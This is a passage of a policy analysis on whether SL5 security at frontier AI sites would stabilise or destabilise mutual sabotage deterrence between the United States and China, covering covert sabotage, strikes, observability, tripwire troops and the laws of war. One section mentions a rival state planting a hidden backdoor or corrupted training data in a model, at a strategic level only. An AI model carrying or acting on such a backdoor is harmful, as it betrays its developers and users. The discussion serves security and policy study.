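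### Could covert sabotage still get in?

Malware can damage even a fortified site, as it did at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's main halls were underground and under military guard, and its control systems weren't connected to the internet. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, still got in, probably on an infected USB drive or a contractor's computer, and destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. An SL5 site would have much stricter rules for incoming files and visiting technicians than Natanz apparently had, but the attack shows that an air gap isn't a complete defence.

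SL5's limits on outgoing data do little to stop a saboteur, who may need to get only a few kilobytes of malicious code into the building, whereas a thief has to get terabytes out. Screening of incoming data can't yet reliably catch a sophisticated attacker. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who corrupted both the software and the training data could do more damage than by corrupting either alone.

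RAND's feasibility scores don't measure how often such an attack would succeed, because RAND scored attempts to get at the weights, not attempts to damage a project. But even a site that met SL5 wouldn't stop every operation, and a state that tried several routes over several years might well succeed once.

One success might not achieve much, though. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training. If they notice damage, they can return to an earlier copy. Suppose that each act of sabotage goes unnoticed for three weeks and costs the developer three weeks of work. Delaying the project by six months would then take about nine of them:

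26 weeks ÷ 3 weeks ≈ 9

Attacks on hardware have limits too. According to MIRI, Stuxnet probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. A company that saw its chips failing could turn off the power before the attack spread to the rest. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it. He acknowledges the sample is small.

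A hidden backdoor could do more lasting harm than a ruined training run, because the developer might never find it. Delaney notes that China could insert one in an American model, or just claim that it had, and make the US government afraid to use the model for military purposes. Under SL5, a developer that had approved every program and kept good records could dismiss a false claim with more confidence, although it could never completely rule out a backdoor.

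SL5 would therefore remove some of a rival's covert options and make the others less reliable. But if MIRI is right that covert sabotage couldn't stop a determined project anyway, limiting these options may do little harm to stability.

### Attacks from outside the fence

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of ballistic attacks, a "dangerously unstable situation". The conclusion follows, but SL5 wouldn't make AI projects that resistant, because it mostly protects what is inside the building.

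The power supply is the most obvious weak point. In April 2013, someone fired rifles at the Metcalf electrical substation in California and damaged 17 transformers. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took almost a month and the police never caught the attackers. Delaney suggests that China could secretly hire American criminals to damage a data centre's grid connection, cut its fibre-optic cables or blow up the data centre itself. Cutting cables would be less useful against an SL5 site, since its secure network has no outside connections. This could still cut off researchers in other offices, but training could continue. Destroying the site's main transformers could stop training for months or longer if the company had no spares.

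A cyberattack on the grid would be less precise, because the same power lines might serve homes and hospitals. Hendrycks and Khoja note that US generals have indicated they might respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Such an attack could be riskier for the attacker than blowing up one transformer, even though it comes lower on the ladder. If the site had its own power plant, an attacker could target that plant without causing a blackout elsewhere.

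A rival could also put pressure on suppliers. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. IAPS describes data centres' reliance on Chinese components as both a chokepoint and a way in for saboteurs, so China might be able to delay construction by refusing to export a part. The damage would be hard to confine to one project. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) explains that a shortage of copper, transformer steel or photonic components would slow both civilian computing and the military.

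This would work much better against a project years from success than one weeks away. A company with half a million chips already installed could keep training after an export ban, at least until too many parts failed. The sabotage that SL5 prevents, such as corrupting a training run, is valuable to a rival partly because it works on a project that is already running. Without it, a government that noticed the danger late would have to choose mainly between physical attack and doing nothing.

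### Could a rival tell when to act?

A rival that can't see inside the site may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Jason Ross Arnold described both mistakes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The United States might see China buying chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake the purchases for an attempt to build superintelligence. Or it might fail to notice that Chinese researchers had found a much better way to design models.

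SL5 would hide some signs of progress much better than others. A gigawatt campus is easy to spot, and a rival can estimate how many chips it holds from its size and power use. Arnold argues that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data may matter as much as chips, and satellites can't photograph any of those. The success of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, surprised senior US officials in January 2025, even though DeepSeek didn't have SL5 security.

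Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing a red line at a large fleet of AI systems developing the next generation of AI with no human researchers involved. From outside, a campus doing this might look the same as one training a chatbot. A company could also keep its best model for internal use, so foreign agents couldn't test it by signing up as customers.

A spy inside the building might not know either. MIRI notes that even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and that better tools can improve a finished model a lot. The move to automated research may also be gradual, with no single day when the project crosses the line. SL5 would add to the uncertainty that already exists.

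A rival may learn more from the project's people than from its computers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered human intelligence threats highly feasible for every class of attacker, and identified casual conversations and conference talks as major risks. They also use a separate scale for the security of research ideas, so a company could protect its weights at one level and its ideas at a lower one. A company that met SL5 for its weights but let researchers talk fairly freely would give rivals a rough picture of its progress. The SL5 draft covers research as well as weights, so rivals would learn less about the progress of a company that followed it.

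Switching to SL5 could alarm a rival. Foreign intelligence officers can read the draft standard, which is meant largely for labs close to automating AI research. If they saw a leading company cut its network connections, rescreen its staff and move its researchers into windowless rooms, they could reasonably conclude that it was close to doing so. Since the switch should take no more than six months, they would also know they had little time left to recruit an insider or plant malicious code.

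A company could avoid some of this by adopting SL5 before it had anything especially dangerous to protect. Its government could also tell rivals in advance what the switch meant, though they might not believe it.

Inspections might reassure a rival more than promises would. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and technology that verifies where chips are. A foreign inspector in a Red Zone would conflict with almost every SL5 rule, but a short signed report on how the developer was using its chips might not. A ten-kilobyte daily report would total less than 4 megabytes a year, a tiny fraction of what even the strictest RAND cap allows out. The rival would still need a reason to trust the device that produced the report, and the developer would need to ensure that the device couldn't leak anything else.

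Getting states to accept inspections is harder. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push them to accept. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it couldn't detect without the inspections. The state could threaten a different target, such as an ordinary data centre or something unrelated to AI, but that would be much closer to blackmail.

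Leaving a project open to espionage is a flawed substitute. As Arnold points out in an essay for AI Frontiers, spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing secrets to get ahead. A security gap that let China monitor the project would also be open to Russia, and either country could use it to steal the weights.

### Would a rival be more likely to strike?

SL5 makes both theft and sabotage difficult, which removes two alternatives to a strike. Delaney argues that if China could still steal American models well into a period of rapid AI progress, the United States might never gain a large lead, and China would have no need to attack. He adds that even with the same models, China might lack the chips to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer "outright preventive war" if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's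 project or stealing its best models.

A government might also do nothing. Striking another nuclear power is so dangerous that many leaders who would have approved a cyberattack would refuse to approve a missile. SL5 could then reduce the number of attacks while increasing the number of strikes. Suppose that in 100 crises over an ordinary data centre, a rival would use covert sabotage in 50, strike in 5 and hold back in 45. SL5 then rules out covert sabotage, and the rival strikes instead in a fifth of those 50 cases:

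| | Without SL5 | With SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 50 | 0 |
| Strike | 5 | 15 |
| No attack | 45 | 85 |

The total number of attacks falls from 55 to 15, but the number of strikes triples. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the share of leaders who would strike instead. If none would, SL5 would be purely beneficial in this example. That share probably depends most on how certain a government is that the project would destroy its power, and there isn't yet enough evidence to estimate the share well.

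Delaney's own probabilities give some idea of how uncertain MAIM is even without SL5. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If both happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

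0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

SL5 would probably lower the second number by making moderate attacks less effective. It might also lower the third, since a government whose territory had just been bombed would find it harder to back down than one whose training run had failed for no clear reason. It might raise the first, because China could no longer count on stealing the model. If SL5 raised the first number to 80% and lowered the other two to 40% each, the product would be about 13%. MAIM would then be much less likely to slow AI development, but an attempt would be more likely to end in war.

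Iran's nuclear programme is the closest historical case. Stuxnet damaged Natanz around 2010, assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists over the following decade, and Israel and the United States openly bombed nuclear sites in June 2025. The attackers used covert methods for some 15 years before striking openly, which supports the idea that options short of open attack can postpone a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China do, so a state considering an attack on either would have to be far more cautious.

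Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles apparently can't carry out a strike that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear. American leaders who saw missiles approaching Texas might assume they were nuclear and respond before they landed. Iran could hit data centres in the Gulf with drones because it was close to them. A more distant attacker might avoid the risk of a strike being mistaken for a nuclear one by smuggling drones into the country and launching them near the site, as Ukraine did when it attacked Russian air bases in June 2025. Guards would have some chance of catching the people who launched the drones.

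### One target or hundreds?

SL5 could make a strike more effective by giving the attacker fewer targets. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that MAIM's threats weren't credible. Mazarr later restated one of their reasons in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which was that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

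That objection is strongest when a project can easily move from one data centre to another. The SL5 draft's single-site rule for Weight Enclaves makes moving harder. If a company had only one SL5 site, an attacker could stop the most advanced work by destroying one campus instead of hundreds. This would make a rival state's deterrent threat more believable, and it would leave the company's own government defending a more tempting target in a crisis.

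The advantage depends on the victim continuing to follow the SL5 rules. If the company had a copy of the weights elsewhere, it could resume work in an ordinary data centre within days or weeks, and the strike would fall well short of the six-month delay in Delaney's definition. If it instead built another SL5 site at the pace of the Army's project at Dugway, the delay would be 30 to 42 months. A government that had been bombed would probably care more about catching up than about strict security. The rival might then find the weights easier to steal than before, which could make a strike more attractive to a state that wanted the model as well as the delay.

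A strike could also push the project into secrecy and into underground sites. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, before it began operating, and Iraq responded by expanding a secret programme to enrich uranium. A gigawatt AI campus would be harder to hide than an enrichment programme, but the project could disperse its chips, put some of them underground and reveal less about its work.

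Two sites would be much better than one. An attacker with an independent 80% chance of destroying each site would have a 64% chance of destroying both, and a 33% chance of destroying all of five. Each site would need to be a separate SL5 facility with an up-to-date copy of the weights and enough chips to carry on the work alone. An attacker who knew of a common weakness, such as a shared transformer supplier, would have better odds than these.

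Some RAND researchers have recently argued for this kind of resilience over mutual sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to hide, disperse, harden and actively defend its AI infrastructure. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear deterrence was stable when neither side could gain by striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes an AI ecosystem that can survive an attack, so that rivals have less reason to launch one.

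Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to be able to see and disrupt each other's projects. Mazarr also wants good intelligence about rivals, but wants targets to be hard to destroy. A single SL5 site fits neither plan well, because it is harder to see into than Hendrycks and Khoja would like and easier to destroy than Mazarr would like.

The disagreement is partly about how fast AI will improve. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so no state would face a sudden moment at which it had to strike or surrender. A well-hidden SL5 project would then be less frightening, because rivals would have time to see its results and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could produce an overwhelming lead in months or years. If they are right, both hiding the project and losing its weights could be very dangerous.

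### Would soldiers at the gate deter an attack?

Soldiers couldn't stop a missile, but killing them might make retaliation more certain. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument about the small American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War, which had no hope of defeating the Soviet army. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he asked what the troops could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would make it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. Strategists call such a force a tripwire.

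Military guards acting as a tripwire add the most deterrence where the victim's response would otherwise be in doubt. A missile strike on Texas would be an attack on the United States even if it killed nobody, so guards there would add little. They might matter more at an American company's data centre in the Gulf, which the US government has no clear obligation to defend. A rival might expect Washington to tolerate the loss of a building there, but not the deaths of 50 American soldiers.

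Even there, the effect is uncertain. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued that small forces often fail to deter an attack, because the soldiers' deaths may not lead to a wider war and an attacker may expect to achieve its aim before reinforcements arrive. The second problem would be especially serious for a data centre, since a missile strike could be over in minutes.

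*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes building data centres far from cities. Stationing soldiers at them would also undermine that proposal, because it would put more people in danger and make a strike harder to contain. This added danger might be an advantage for a government that wanted to protect its project above all else. But a rival might see troops around a company's data centre as a sign that the army had taken over the project, and become more afraid of it.

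### Would it be a lawful target?

The uniform of the guards has less effect on whether a data centre is a lawful target than what its computers do. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, limits attacks on objects to military objectives. An object has to meet both parts of a test:

- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
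- Destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States isn't, but it uses a similar definition and reads it more broadly to include some objects that help sustain a war.

Posting soldiers at a data centre that only trains a commercial chatbot wouldn't by itself mean that the building contributes to military action, although the soldiers would generally be lawful targets in an armed conflict. A data centre used to plan air strikes would probably qualify as a military target even if its guards were private. The Army's hope of combining commercial computing with sensitive military data on the same campuses could therefore matter much more to their legal status than its choice of guards.

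A model under development is a harder case. Lawyers generally take "purpose" to mean an intended future use, so an attacker could argue that a project meant to produce new weapons already qualifies. The developer could reply that the model also has many civilian uses and that any military advantage is still speculative, and both sides could be right.

The line between civilian computing and military command is already hard to draw, and FPRI concludes that it "has effectively vanished". *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes how Iran followed its strikes on Amazon's data centres with a target list naming dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies. Under Article 52(2), Iran would have to justify each target, because listing a company doesn't make all of its buildings military objectives.

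An attacker also has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Technicians and private guards generally count as civilians in that calculation, while soldiers don't. Replacing private guards with troops could therefore make a strike slightly easier to justify legally, while also making retaliation more likely.

The protocol gives nuclear power plants and dams special protection, which they keep even if a state places weapons beside them purely to defend them. It has no such rule for data centres. Air defences around an SL5 site would themselves be military objectives, so an attacker could lawfully target them in a war even if the data centre was civilian.

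All of these rules apply once an armed conflict has begun, but MAIM is mostly about what a state might do in peacetime, when the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war, and that sabotage would be a proportionate response. That is a very broad reading of self-defence, since training a model isn't an armed attack. Israel defended its bombing of the Osirak reactor on similar grounds, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike, but by then the reactor had been destroyed.
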